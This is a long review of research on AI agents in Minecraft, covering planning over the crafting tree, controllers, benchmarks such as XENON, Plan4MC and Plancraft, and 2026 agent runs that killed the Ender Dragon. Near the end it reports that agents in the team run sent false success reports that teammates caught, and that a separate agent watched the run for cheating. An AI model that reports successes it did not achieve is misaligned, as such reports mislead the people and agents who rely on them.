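The number of diamonds required makes little difference up to five, but success falls by more than half at seven or eight. An agent that needs several rare finds within one time limit should show this pattern, as in the earlier example of the diamond shovel and pickaxe. Planning is hardly any more difficult, because "mine 8 diamonds" is the same sub-goal as "mine 1 diamond" with a different number.

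The drop is even sharper for gold. XENON made golden boots, which take four ingots, in 75% of attempts. In 74 attempts, it never made golden leggings or a golden chestplate, which take seven and eight ingots. STEVE-1 never collected more than seven units of gold in one episode in any experiment.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to the controller, but the procedure for placing ore may also contribute. The procedure places ore at most once per height level in an episode, and gold appears at only about a dozen levels, which it shares with redstone. Even a good searcher might struggle to collect eight pieces there.

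### Taking away correct knowledge

In another comparison, Lee and colleagues kept the controller and the extra ore but changed XENON's graph of item requirements. In one version, XENON first explored for 400 episodes of up to 30 minutes each, choosing its own goals. By then its graph had the correct requirements for about 60% of the 67 goal items. The last column of the table shows a version that used the initial graph, with no learning from exploration. That version also lacked two smaller features, the memory of failed actions and the rescue of a stuck controller.

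| Tier | Correct graph | Learned graph | Initial graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 95% | 85% | 54% |
| Stone | 93% | 81% | 39% |
| Iron | 83% | 46% | 10% |
| Gold | 73% | 74% | 45% |
| Redstone | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Diamond | 75% | 64% | 26% |
| Armor | 61% | 28% | 0% |

Missing knowledge doesn't affect deeper items more than shallower ones. A ladder has depth 5 and needs only wood, but XENON made one in none of 31 attempts with the learned graph, compared with 54 of 57 with the correct graph. The same agent made a golden pickaxe, which has depth 14, in 76% of attempts.

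The human-written plans explain much of this pattern. XENON can use them to guess the requirements of tools with similar names, but no plan covers anything like a ladder. With the initial graph, the agent even did better at gold and diamond than at iron.

For most items, a wrong graph meant complete failure. With the learned graph, XENON never made seven of the 16 iron-tier items, including buckets and shears, in 308 attempts. On the other nine it averaged 82%, almost the same as the 83% it averaged with the correct graph. Its 46% average for the whole tier therefore combines high success on nine items with no success on the other seven.

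On the redstone goals, a weak controller caused a planning failure. The language model's first guesses for all six goals were completely wrong. After several revisions fail, XENON tries to collect eight of every material it has used in recipes, in case the right ones are among them. STEVE-1, the controller, can't gather that much. XENON therefore never got an example of redstone used as an ingredient, so it couldn't suggest redstone for any other item.

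When Lee and colleagues used code control through Mineflayer, which gathers materials far more reliably, XENON learned the requirements of five of the six redstone items. In a text-only version of the game it learned all six. The redstone failures happened because the controller couldn't carry out the exploration, which left the planner with bad information. The plans in the final test wouldn't reveal this cause on their own.

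### Less time and no search skill

Lee and colleagues kept the time limits fixed. *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of time directly with an older agent, Plan4MC. Plan4MC has separately trained skills for finding things and for mining or fighting them, and it crafts with a single command. ChatGPT wrote the agent's dependency graph in advance, and the researchers corrected six mistakes in 55 entries. A program searches the graph backwards from the goal and makes a new plan after every skill the agent tries.

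Yuan and colleagues tested 40 tasks in four groups, with 30 episodes per task. They then changed one part of the agent or test at a time:

| Version | Wood | Stone | Iron | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 42% | 29% | 27% | 32% |
| Half the time | 34% | 16% | 14% | 28% |
| No search skill | 19% | 10% | 24% | 17% |
| One plan, no retries | 18% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| ChatGPT as planner | 26% | 7% | 3% | 25% |

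The useful comparisons are between rows. The columns aren't comparable with each other because in the iron tasks the agent starts with supplies and blocks break ten times as fast.

Halving the time limit reduced success by about a fifth on wood tasks and by nearly half on stone and iron tasks. The normal limit was twice the estimated length of the first plan, so halving it left almost no time to repeat failed steps. The first plans had 4 to 13 steps for wood, 7 to 30 for stone and 30 to 121 for iron, counting repeats. An agent with a longer plan has more failures to repair, so a shorter time limit reduces its success more.

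The agent needed retries to complete the longer tasks. When it made one plan and stopped at the first failed skill, it never completed a stone or iron task in 600 episodes.

Removing the search skill from Plan4MC cut success by more than half on wood and stone tasks. The success rate for a single attempt to harvest a log fell from 33% to 5%, and for cobblestone it fell from 26% to 6%. Success on the iron tasks barely changed, which supports the explanation, because Plan4MC digs for iron ore without using the search skill.

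Replacing the graph search with ChatGPT reduced success from 27% to 3% on iron tasks but only from 32% to 25% on animal tasks, where no first plan had more than 11 steps. The trained skills stayed the same, so the change of planner caused the losses. The loss could be larger on iron tasks even if ChatGPT was no worse at later decisions than at earlier ones, because longer plans give it more chances to make a mistake. The experiment used a 2023 model, and current ones are much better.

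### Handing over between planner and controller

An agent can also fail between planning and control by misjudging when a sub-goal is finished. It may move on too soon and lack an item it needs later, or continue after the sub-goal is done, which wastes time and may undo its progress.

*HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, October 2026) tested how much this matters. Its agent uses all of the game's native controls, including the crafting menus. GPT-4o chooses the sub-goals, and a trained 7-billion-parameter network carries them out. The researchers kept both models fixed and compared two ways of connecting them.

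In the simple version, the controller works on each instruction for a preset time and then stops. In the full version, a small detector monitors the screen and stops the controller after detecting twice in a row that the sub-goal is complete. The system then checks the screen for the new item and updates its record of progress. It then continues, tries again or queries GPT-4o for a new sub-goal.

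The full version raised success on 14 long tasks from 10.7% to 25.0%. The tasks include making an iron tool, cooking dinner and finding the way back to a camp. Success on short, single-skill tasks hardly changed, rising from 81.2% to 85.0% on one benchmark and falling from 37.8% to 37.4% on another. The agent used its individual skills more effectively, although the controller had not become much better at them.

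An extra stage of reward training raised the controller's score on the first short-task benchmark from 65.1% to 80.7%, but success on the long tasks stayed at 14.3%.

These long-task figures may be imprecise. They are all multiples of 1/28, which is consistent with 28 attempts per version, although Tang and colleagues report averaging over repeated evaluations. With 28 attempts, the gain from 10.7% to 25.0% would be four more successes, seven instead of three, which could easily be chance. The same table lists 14.3% for what seems to be the same trained controller without the full system. The full system's 25.0% is more than double the 10.7% but only three quarters higher than the 14.3%. The share of intermediate milestones reached also rose, from 17.9% to 28.6%, which makes a real improvement more likely.

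The full version adds the detector, the check, the memory and the replanning at once, so the result can't show which helped most. On a test set with equal numbers of finished and unfinished sub-goals, the detector was right 86% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5 and 70% for GPT-4o, neither of which had special training for this job.

The remaining failures often occur because one sub-goal leaves the controller in a state that makes the next one harder. The controller may stop with half a recipe in the crafting menu, so the next attempt starts from an arrangement that was not in its training data. It may find a useful place but be unable to return to it. It may also recover from a mistake but use up the time it needed for later steps.

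### Small planners and a weak controller

Lee and colleagues' planner comparison uses a very small language model. A larger one would probably leave fewer items out of a long plan. Optimus-1 with GPT-4V made about twice as many iron items in its original test as in the rerun with the small model, although its diamond rate was about the same. XENON's large advantage therefore shows that a better planning method can compensate for a weak model, but not how much the method would help a current model.

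In *MineEvolve*'s rerun, Optimus-1 with GPT-5.5 still did far worse than XENON does with its small model. But the two studies may have supplied different amounts of ore, which alone could explain a large gap. Running Optimus-1 with GPT-5.5 in Lee and colleagues' two worlds would show whether ore explains this one.

Better language models help little if the agent fails before it needs them. *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as planners for JARVIS-1 and Optimus-1 on 12 chains of tasks. Optimus-1 completed 3.4% to 4.9% of the stages, depending on the model, but its controller completed 8.1% without a planner. JARVIS-1 also did worse with every planner than without one.

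This seems to contradict *MineEvolve*, in which every planner helped STEVE-1 greatly. One possible reason is that Song and colleagues break each chain into stages with their own goals, so a controller may not need a planner to give it the order of the steps. Many of their runs also ended while the agent was still collecting wood or crafting its first items, before a planner's knowledge of iron and diamond could affect the result.

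The result for the ordinary game applies mainly to STEVE-1. A controller that remembered where it had seen ore, or searched caves well, might gather enough iron and diamonds for planning errors to matter in the ordinary game too. Lee and colleagues' instant crafting and smelting commands also mask a kind of failure that is common in agents with full native control. HiSTEVE still has trouble with crafting menus, and Wu and colleagues found the same problem with StructAgent.

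Other controllers can benefit from a planner without being trained to work with it. Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, trained a controller based on DreamerV3 to follow written instructions, then connected it to four language models without retraining it. They tested it in seven environments, including MineRL's diamond task. GPT-4o did better in every environment when it gave instructions to this controller than when it chose the low-level actions itself. The controller also did better with instructions than without them. Replacing STEVE-1 with such a controller in Lee and colleagues' comparison of worlds would show how much of the failure at diamond is specific to STEVE-1.

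## Planning with the control problem removed

If every action worked, a diamond pickaxe would be an easy goal to plan for. A short program given the recipes can find a valid plan without trial and error. Language models have more trouble because they get recipes wrong, make mistakes in longer chains or repeat an action that doesn't work. Researchers can study these weaknesses in tests where the agent doesn't have to walk, search or dig.

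### Working backwards from the goal

A program with the correct dependency graph can plan for any item as follows:

1. Put the goal on a list of needed items.
2. Pick a listed item whose total can't rise any more, because the program has already dealt with everything that requires it.
3. Work out how many rounds of its recipe to make.
4. Add the ingredients for those rounds to the list, plus one of each tool or station required.
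5. Repeat until every item has had its turn, then carry out the steps in reverse order.

The third step uses a simple formula:

rounds = units needed ÷ units made per round, rounded up

The order in step 2 matters because of the rounding. Running the stick recipe twice makes enough sticks for all four pickaxes, but a program that calculated the sticks for each pickaxe separately would run it four times. It would use eight planks on sticks instead of four, and would need a fourth log.

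The graph for a diamond pickaxe has 13 items and, leaving out fuel, 22 arrows. The program handles each item and arrow once, so the work grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. It also never has to undo a choice, because making one item in an open world doesn't rule out making another. A player who runs out of planks can chop down another tree.

### What would make the plan harder

A fixed supply of materials would force the planner to choose between uses. Three iron ingots make either a bucket or an iron pickaxe. If the agent can't mine more iron, making the bucket first leaves it without the pickaxe it needs to mine diamond.

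Limited storage matters little when making a diamond pickaxe, because the plan involves 13 kinds of item and a player can carry 36 stacks. A project with many more materials would require deciding what to store and what to throw away.

Alternative recipes make it harder to find the most efficient plan, but not to find a valid one. Ten items with two recipes each allow 1,024 combinations, and the best recipe for one item can depend on the recipes chosen for others because items share ingredients. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

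Unknown recipes are a bigger obstacle, since the program then has no arrows to trace. With 30 kinds of material, there are 4,060 possible sets of three ingredients, ignoring quantities. If spare materials do no harm, though, an agent can gather plenty of everything and then try to make the item, instead of testing the sets one by one. The version of the ADAM agent that Lee and colleagues tested tries to collect eight of every resource it has used before it attempts a new item. This avoids a hard search over recipes but gives the controller more to gather. ADAM learned the exact requirements of about 60% of the 67 goals with code control, but only about 10% with the weaker STEVE-1 controller.

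Planning becomes much harder when the planner has to deal with geography. The 13-step plan is short because it treats "mine three iron ore" as a single step and leaves the controller to find the ore. *MinePlanner* (Hill, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a planner has to reason about every block. Its 45 tasks, which cover 15 types in three sizes, range from walking to a given spot to building a log cabin. The world is flat and actions are deterministic. The agent can break any block without a tool, so the benchmark has no technology tree.

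The researchers wrote each task in PDDL, a standard language for describing a starting state, the possible actions and a goal. They then ran two classical planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions from the start to the goal. Each program had two hours and 250 GB of memory per task. Fast Downward solved five of the 45 tasks and ENHSP-20 solved three, all in the smallest size.

The size of the world mattered more than the length of the plan:

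| Task | Size | Actions in a human's solution | Facts describing the start | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a log | Easy | 3 | 767 | Solved in about 4 minutes |
| Pick up a log | Medium | 4 | 1,881 | Failed |
| Pick up a log | Hard | 5 | 43,859 | Failed |
| Pick up a plank and place it | Easy | 16 | 767 | Solved in about 19 minutes |

Fast Downward solved a 16-action task in a small world but not a four-action task in a larger one. Before it searches, it translates general actions into specific ones, such as breaking a particular block from a particular position. On the walking task, translation time grew exponentially with the size of the world, and on most tasks the program ran out of memory before the search began.

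Hill and colleagues also tried a method meant to remove irrelevant objects before planning, but it didn't remove any. It couldn't run on the large worlds, which have the most irrelevant objects, because it needs the same kind of translation first. A person who wants a log ignores distant houses without thinking about them. The dependency graph for the technology tree similarly leaves out everything except items and recipes.

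### Whether the tasks test enough

Because the order of steps is so easy to compute, some researchers doubt it is worth testing. Liu, Li and colleagues argue in the 2025 conference paper *ODYSSEY* that technology-tree tasks only test whether a language model can order crafting steps within a small set of possibilities. They want tests with several workable solutions.

Their own agent supports the argument. It plays through code and has a library of 40 basic skills and 183 combined ones. Each combined skill checks its own prerequisites. If the agent calls the skill for mining a diamond without an iron pickaxe, the program first runs the skill for making one, which in turn checks for iron, and so on. The language model doesn't have to plan any of this. Liu and colleagues ran the library 120 times on each of five goals:

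| Goal | Average time | Success within 2 min | Within 5 min | Within 10 min | Within 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 0.6 min | 95.8% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Wooden tool | 1.0 min | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Stone tool | 1.5 min | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Iron tool | 4.4 min | 0% | 76.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Diamond | 6.5 min | 0% | 21.7% | 92.5% | 100% |

With a five-minute limit, the program's success rate falls from 97.5% at the stone tier to 21.7% at the diamond tier, but it doesn't fall with a 15-minute limit. The program has the same correct plan in both cases, so a steep decline by tier can come entirely from the time limit.

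Instead of these tasks, the researchers propose goals such as defeating a given monster. The agent has to decide which weapons and armour are worth making, and many choices could work. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers drawn from the Minecraft wiki. It won 58 of 64 attempts against single monsters but 9 of 24 against groups. Without that training, the same model won 37 against single monsters and 3 against groups.

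These goals require more judgement, but their results are harder to interpret. An agent that loses to three zombies may have made too little armour, or it may have fought badly. When the goal is an iron pickaxe, experimenters know exactly what a correct plan contains, so they can check the agent's plan against it.

The criticism applies most strongly to agents that use a program to work out the prerequisites. A language model that has to write the whole plan can still leave out sub-goals, as Optimus-1 often did with a small model. Researchers can also change a recipe in technology-tree tasks while keeping everything else the same, to test whether an agent can plan with rules it hasn't memorised.

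### Crafting from a fixed inventory

*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) removes the landscape and keeps only the crafting menu. The agent receives a goal and a fixed set of materials. It can smelt an item or move items between numbered slots, including the nine slots of the crafting grid. To make a green bed, for example, it might smelt a cactus into green dye, put the dye and a white bed into the grid, and take out the result.

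Each task also includes 4, 8 or 16 kinds of item that the agent doesn't need. The agent fails if it doesn't make the goal item within 30 steps. In 17% of the tasks, the researchers removed a key material, so the goal is impossible and the agent should say so.

A planner written for comparison starts from the given materials, tries sequences of recipes until it has the goal item, and turns the shortest sequence it finds into individual moves. Its plans are efficient but not always the shortest possible, because an agent can sometimes combine moves from different recipes. A general planning program would also have difficulty here, since the game has 859 possible recipes, 976 items, 46 slots and stacks of up to 64. The special-purpose planner keeps the search manageable by considering only recipes that can contribute to the goal.

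The language models, from 2024 and 2025, did much worse than the planner, even when they read the inventory as text. The table gives their success on solvable tasks when they could write down their thoughts between actions. In the last four columns, they could also look up the correct recipe for any item.

| Model | All tasks, no lookup | All tasks, lookup | Easy, lookup | Medium, lookup | Hard, lookup |
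|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 67% | 91% | 83% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20% | 52% | 83% | 69% | 8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20% | 30% | 48% | 38% | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 23% | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 22% | 44% | 14% | 2% |

The best model's success rate rose from 26% to 67% when it could look up recipes, which means many of its failures came from not knowing a recipe or where the ingredients go in the grid. But even with every recipe available, it failed more than two thirds of the hard tasks, which involve more items and more recipes. It succeeded at 80% of tasks that needed only recipes with a fixed layout, and at 42% of tasks that mixed different types of recipe.

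The 30-step limit probably accounts for part of the drop on hard tasks. When Llama 3.3 70B succeeded, it used about four more actions than the planner on average. Four extra actions don't matter on a five-action task, but on a 28-action task the agent reaches the limit before it finishes.

When Dagan and colleagues let the models declare a task impossible, Llama 3.1 8B often gave up on tasks it could have solved, and its overall success fell from 22% to 12%. Llama 3.3 70B lost only two percentage points and was the best at recognising impossible tasks, with an F1 score of 0.71 (a model scores 1 if it catches every impossible task and never gives up on a solvable one). An agent needs to know the recipe to tell that an ingredient is missing, and without recipe lookup the 70B model's score was 0.45.

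The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,145 of the planner's solutions. Without any lookup, its overall success rose from 4% to 40%, but it reached only 11% on hard tasks, so the training helped this small model far more with short chains than with long ones.

This test still requires some control, because the agent has to put ingredients in the right slots. When the models had to read the menu from a picture, none of the four that viewed it directly succeeded at more than 2% of tasks.

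TextCraft, another crafting test, removes the slots as well. The prompt reprinted in *BiPACE* (2026) gives the agent a list of recipes and three commands to fetch a raw material, craft an item and show the inventory. The agent doesn't need a pickaxe to fetch materials, so TextCraft tests recipe chains but not tool rules. It still requires exact quantities, and the agent can't use part of a recipe.

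### Newer models and teams of agents

Researchers still use Plancraft with newer models, often to study teams of agents. *Agents that Matter* (2026) divides the commands among several agents, so that one can move items and another can smelt them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On Plancraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70% in relative terms. On a financial analysis test, the best kind of team did 81% better than a single agent.

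Agents can share little of the work in a crafting chain, because each step changes the inventory that the next step depends on. The teams also had the same total computing budget as the single agent, and had to use part of it for messages between members. The result therefore applies to dividing a fixed budget, and doesn't show that adding agents with their own budgets would hurt performance.

Current models can plan very well in some other domains when they have the rules. PlanBench is a collection of planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Some of its sets replace the usual names with misleading ones, so a model can't rely on familiar words. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash solved an average of 97% of the problems in four sets, two of which used misleading names. Adding a PDDL-based method changed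 its average by only 0.1 percentage points. GPT-5-mini averaged 77% alone and 92% with the method.

These puzzles don't have Minecraft's recipes or quantities, so the scores don't apply directly to Minecraft. But given those scores, a 13-step chain with known rules is probably no longer a serious obstacle for the best models. Plancraft's low scores on hard tasks are better evidence about small models from 2024 and 2025 than about the best models.

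### Remembering the recipes

Most technology-tree tests don't supply the recipes, so they test memory as well as planning. XENON's small language model knew the right ingredients for only 23% of items and the exact quantities for 8%. Lee and colleagues found that for 57% of items it left out something necessary, and for 57% it added something unnecessary. Its quantities were off by about two units on average, and were more often too low than too high.

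An error about one item can spoil the plans for other items that depend on it. Only 8% of the items on the model's list didn't exist in the game, but 23% depended, directly or through other items, on one that didn't. Even a perfect planner using this graph would send the agent to look for materials that don't exist.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *WALL-E*, tried to correct such beliefs by having an agent learn from its own wrong predictions. A language model predicts whether an action will succeed. The agent then tries the action in the game, and the language model writes a rule to explain what happened, for example, that mining fails without a suitable tool. The system turns each rule into code, throws out rules that make wrong predictions, and keeps a small set that corrects as many of the model's errors as possible. Before acting, the agent revises any step in its plan that is predicted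 to fail.

The researchers tested several versions on four tasks per tier, with a ten-minute limit:

| Version | Wood | Stone | Iron | Gold | Redstone | Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions or rules (DEPS) | 83% | 41% | 33% | 22% | 17% | 24% | 37% |
| Predictions without rules | 86% | 44% | 35% | 19% | 19% | 26% | 38% |
| Rules given to the planner | 94% | 89% | 67% | 33% | 43% | 41% | 61% |
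| Predictions corrected by rules | 98% | 91% | 63% | 69% | 48% | 46% | 69% |

Predictions alone hardly helped. If a language model wrongly believes that a stone pickaxe can mine diamonds, it will plan that step and then predict that the step will work. Adding the learned rules nearly doubled the average success rate, so a lack of accurate knowledge had caused many of the failures.

The agents still had to carry out their plans in the game, but control must have been much easier than in the original DEPS study. Within ten minutes, DEPS made or mined diamond-tier items in 24% of attempts in this study, but found a diamond in only 0.6% of attempts in the original. Because control caused fewer failures, better knowledge could raise success more.

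*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that also builds a graph of what each item requires and a map of what the agent has seen. In Mars, a simpler world similar to Minecraft, the successor beat earlier agents' success rates by 16% to 52%.

### Changing the rules

A model that has memorised Minecraft's recipes can produce a correct plan without working anything out. Researchers can check for this by changing the rules, as Lee and colleagues did in the text-only MC-TextWorld. In one set of tests, they replaced an ingredient in some recipes with a random one. In another, they changed the action, so that the agent had to "mine" or "smelt" an item it would normally craft. The agents had 3,000 steps to learn the requirements of the 67 goals by trial and error.

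The researchers compared XENON's own correction program with versions in which the language model had to correct itself after a failure, or in which nothing corrected the agent's beliefs. The table gives the share of goals whose requirements each version had exactly right at the end, under the largest rule changes:

| Ingredients corrected by | Actions corrected by | Normal rules | Ingredients changed | Actions changed | Both changed |
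|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Program | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Program | Language model | 93% | 93% | 12% | 12% |
| Language model | Program | 57% | 30% | 57% | 29% |
| Nothing | Program | 53% | 13% | 53% | 13% |
| Nothing | Nothing | 46% | 13% | 19% | 11% |

The second row is the most striking. There are only three possible actions, so an agent that fails to craft an item needs to try at most two others. The language model usually corrected its actions under the normal rules, but it mostly failed when the right action made no sense in English, such as smelting a crafting table. XENON's program avoids this problem by no longer offering the model actions that keep failing.

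The largest changes directly affected only a few goals but reduced accuracy on many more. For example, an agent that can't make a stone pickaxe under the new rules can't learn about items that require iron. Outdated information causes the same problem. When Lee and colleagues gave agents the game's normal dependency graph and then changed the rules, XENON obtained far more of the goal items than agents that trusted the graph or asked a language model to fix it.

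In another test, the rules changed halfway through a run. The researchers told the agents which seven items had changed, but not how. XENON relearned all seven every time. When only the ingredients had changed, agents without XENON's program also relearned many of the items, with ADAM averaging 83% and an agent that asked the language model to correct itself averaging 80%. ADAM collects some of everything, which works well in a text world because gathering is easy there. But when the actions changed, only XENON relearned any items.

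XENON needs more steps to learn the rules as the number of goals or possible actions grows. With 67 goals and three actions, it needed about 1,400 steps. Raising the number of goals to 120 increased this to about 2,600, while raising the number of actions to 45 increased it to about 10,000. The number of actions matters more because XENON rules out every action for an item before it revises the item's ingredients.

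All of these versions used a 7-billion-parameter model, so the results don't show how a frontier model would respond to the same changes. Gemini-3-flash's scores on disguised puzzles suggest that a strong model could plan with strange recipes if it had them in writing. Discovering the recipes is a different skill, because the model has to notice that a familiar action has failed for a new reason and then try one that seems absurd. Running a frontier model in the altered text world, once with the new recipes in its prompt and once without, would measure the two abilities separately.

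## Long runs by general-purpose models

In 2026 several groups had general-purpose language models try to kill the Ender Dragon, the monster at the end of the game, which is a much longer task than making a diamond pickaxe. Four agents that played through code killed it in 27 hours, after dying 605 times. Models that played from the screen reached the Nether, a dangerous underworld that players visit on the way, but the one that got furthest had gathered only some of the items needed to find the dragon.

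### Code-writing agents in 2023

Voyager (2023) was an early agent that climbed the technology tree by writing its own programs. GPT-4 chose what to try next, wrote a Mineflayer program for it, and rewrote the program if it failed. Voyager saved working programs in a library for later use. Its developers counted the different items it obtained and the rounds of prompting it needed to reach each tier. All three runs reached iron tools, after 21 rounds on average, and one reached a diamond tool, after 102 rounds.

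In *Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the language model broke a goal into sub-goals and chose ready-made commands, called structured actions, for each instead of writing programs. The agent obtained a diamond in about two thirds of its attempts, while MineEvolve, playing from the screen with the much newer GPT-5.5, succeeds at 19% of diamond-tier tasks. The tasks and worlds differ, but easier controls probably explain much of the gap. The *Ghost in the Minecraft* agent also built a shelter with a farm and a portal to the Nether.

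Models were still far from killing the Ender Dragon. In 2022, MineDojo had listed this as a "moonshot" task, with the agent starting empty-handed in a new world.

### The team that killed the dragon

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four agents from Google DeepMind completed this task. Each was a copy of the general-purpose coding agent that the company uses for software work.

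Players travel through three worlds to reach the dragon. They start in the ordinary one, the Overworld, where they build an obsidian frame and light it to open a portal to the Nether. There they collect blaze rods from monsters called blazes. They also need ender pearls from monsters called Endermen. They grind the rods into powder and combine it with the pearls to make Eyes of Ender. An eye thrown in the Overworld flies towards the nearest stronghold, an underground building that contains another portal. Filling the portal's frame with eyes opens the way to the End, where the dragon lives.

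The agents played in a new, randomly generated world on Easy difficulty. They received only one paragraph of instructions about the game, which gave the goal and left them to divide the work among themselves. They also had general instructions to check the results of their actions, build reusable tools and keep notes, as in any other environment.

Each agent wrote a short JavaScript program, ran it through Mineflayer, read the text that came back, and wrote the next one. Half of the programs finished within 33.5 seconds. The game kept running while the agents thought, and each player had a program running only about 40% of the time on average. A fifth agent watched for cheating and reported none.

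The table gives the time at which the team first reached each of thirteen milestones.

| Milestone | Time since start | Time since previous milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Stone tools | 0 h 06 min | 6 min |
| Iron tools | 0 h 14 min | 8 min |
| Bucket | 0 h 14 min | Under 1 min |
| Flint and steel | 1 h 04 min | 50 min |
| Nether portal | 1 h 42 min | 38 min |
| Nether fortress | 2 h 57 min | 1 h 15 min |
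| Ender pearls | 3 h 06 min | 9 min |
| Blaze rods | 4 h 17 min | 1 h 11 min |
| Eyes of Ender | 10 h 43 min | 6 h 26 min |
| Stronghold | 13 h 17 min | 2 h 34 min |
| The End | 13 h 33 min | 16 min |
| All ten crystals destroyed | 26 h 34 min | 13 h 01 min |
| Ender Dragon killed | 27 h 14 min | 40 min |

The iron tier, where agents that play from the screen usually start to fail, took less than 1% of the run. The team had diamonds within two hours. The eye and crystal milestones together took more than 70% of the total time.

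Each of these milestones adds only a short chain of sub-goals. Once a player has pearls and blaze rods, an Eye of Ender takes only two simple crafting steps. The delay came from getting the materials home safely. One agent burned to death with twelve blaze powder in its inventory, and a fireball from a flying monster destroyed a pile of dropped items.

The fight in the End lasted nearly 14 hours, and the dragon killed the players 69 times. Ten crystals on tall pillars heal the dragon, so attacking it achieves little until they are gone. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that the crystals were restoring the dragon to full health. It also worked out that players could reach them without a pickaxe by stacking dirt beside each pillar and climbing up.

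By then the team had been in the End for more than seven hours. The crystals are a well-known part of the fight, and Gemini 4 Argon learned a lot about Minecraft in training, so the agents may have had this information without using it in their plan. This looks like a planning failure that a complete list of crafting recipes wouldn't have prevented.

### How deaths became delays

The 605 deaths average about one every eleven minutes for each player. Many tests of the technology tree end an episode at the first death. If a player died at random at this average rate, it would have a 6% chance of surviving for 30 minutes, the longest time limit in the 67-goal suite. The real risk must have varied a lot, since the Nether and the End are more dangerous than the starting area.

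A few of the deaths were also deliberate. At one point the dragon got stuck, and all four agents jumped into the void within six minutes of each other. They respawned at their beds in the Overworld, and the End, now empty, unloaded, which reset the dragon. Human players also jump into the void as a quick way home.

A player that dies drops everything it was carrying, but the rest of the world stays as it was. The team's portals, bridges and shelters remained after a death, as did the items in its chests. Five and a half hours into the run, for example, a shared chest held 15 ender pearls, so an agent that died in the Nether didn't have to find those again.

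Dropped items vanish after five minutes, so teammates sometimes had to hurry to recover them. On the way to the stronghold, one agent drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, which had taken the team almost 11 hours to obtain. That agent and another told a nearby teammate exactly where the eyes were and when they would disappear. The teammate collected all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare. Otherwise, the team might have had to repeat several hours of work.

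The agents also recorded and reused what they learned. After the fireball destroyed their items, one agent posted a rule for avoiding such losses, and two minutes later another posted the cause and a fix. Nineteen minutes into the run, an agent found a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting, and a function that works around it appears in 655 of the team's 2,783 programs. A counter that stops leftover code from a timed-out program appears in 1,519 of them.

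Shared notes can also spread mistakes. One agent's program announced a success that hadn't happened, and the agent corrected it two minutes later. Another agent burned to death and, one second later, reported returning with twelve blaze powder. A teammate noticed the contradiction within three minutes. If such reports had gone uncorrected, the other agents could have planned around materials that didn't exist.

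The run therefore allowed nearly separate retries for each sub-goal, which makes a long chain far easier to finish than starting over after every failure. The run didn't require reliable execution, and 22% of the team's programs ended in an error.

Faldor and colleagues didn't test how much each form of recovery helped. Four players can recover each other's items, but each of them can also die, and writing messages takes time. Running the same team without the shared notes, or a single agent with all the notes, would help separate these effects.

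### What Mineflayer reveals

Controlling the game through code also removed much of the search problem. Mineflayer gives an agent the exact position of nearby blocks, including ore behind solid rock that a human player would have to dig or explore caves to see. An agent can write a program that finds all the iron ore within 16 blocks, plans a route to each block and mines it.

This explains why a planner can do well here and still fail with STEVE-1, which gathered too little ore for diamond items in the ordinary game even with a correct plan. The iron tools in DeepMind's run are therefore weak evidence that the model could search for iron by looking at the screen.

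The agents still had to find places far beyond the area that Mineflayer could report. They needed more than an hour after lighting the portal to reach a Nether fortress. To find the stronghold, one agent threw two Eyes of Ender from different places and recorded each eye's position every 50 milliseconds. Each throw gave a starting point and a direction on the map. The stronghold should lie where the two lines cross:

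p₁ + s·d₁ = p₂ + t·d₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the starting points, d₁ and d₂ are the directions, and s and t are the unknown distances along the lines. Each point has two map coordinates, so the formula gives two equations, which are enough to solve for s and t. The point the agent calculated was 1.3 km from the team's village and 43 metres from the portal room.

Mineflayer also exposed the dragon's internal state, including a number identifying its current behaviour. The agents used this to write rules for when to approach, which human players have to judge by watching the dragon.

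Faldor and colleagues list this extra information among the limits of their result. They also point out that on Easy difficulty, monsters do less damage than on Normal or Hard, and hunger can't kill a player. Because the model already knew about Minecraft and Mineflayer, the run didn't test whether it could learn an unfamiliar game. The server also restarted six times from recent saves, which paused the game for about 20 minutes in total.

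They cite two community projects that had recently killed the dragon with more help:

- AI Bengineering's agent used one copy of Claude Opus 5 and 37 high-level Minecraft tools. It played on Normal difficulty.
- Rohan Malde's agent paired a planner with a model that selected actions. It played on a fixed seed used for speedruns, in Peaceful difficulty, which removes most of the monsters.

DeepMind's team started with only the standard Mineflayer library and its route-finding plugin, and wrote everything else during the run. Its main advance over these projects is that it received less game-specific help from people. It played on Easy, which is less demanding than the Normal difficulty that AI Bengineering's single agent faced.

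### GPT-6 Astra plays from the screen

In September 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra in Minecraft through ordinary computer use and broadcast the run live. The model set up a partly automatic system for killing blazes and collected six blaze rods. It then found a forest in the Nether, where it killed at least six Endermen and collected three pearls.

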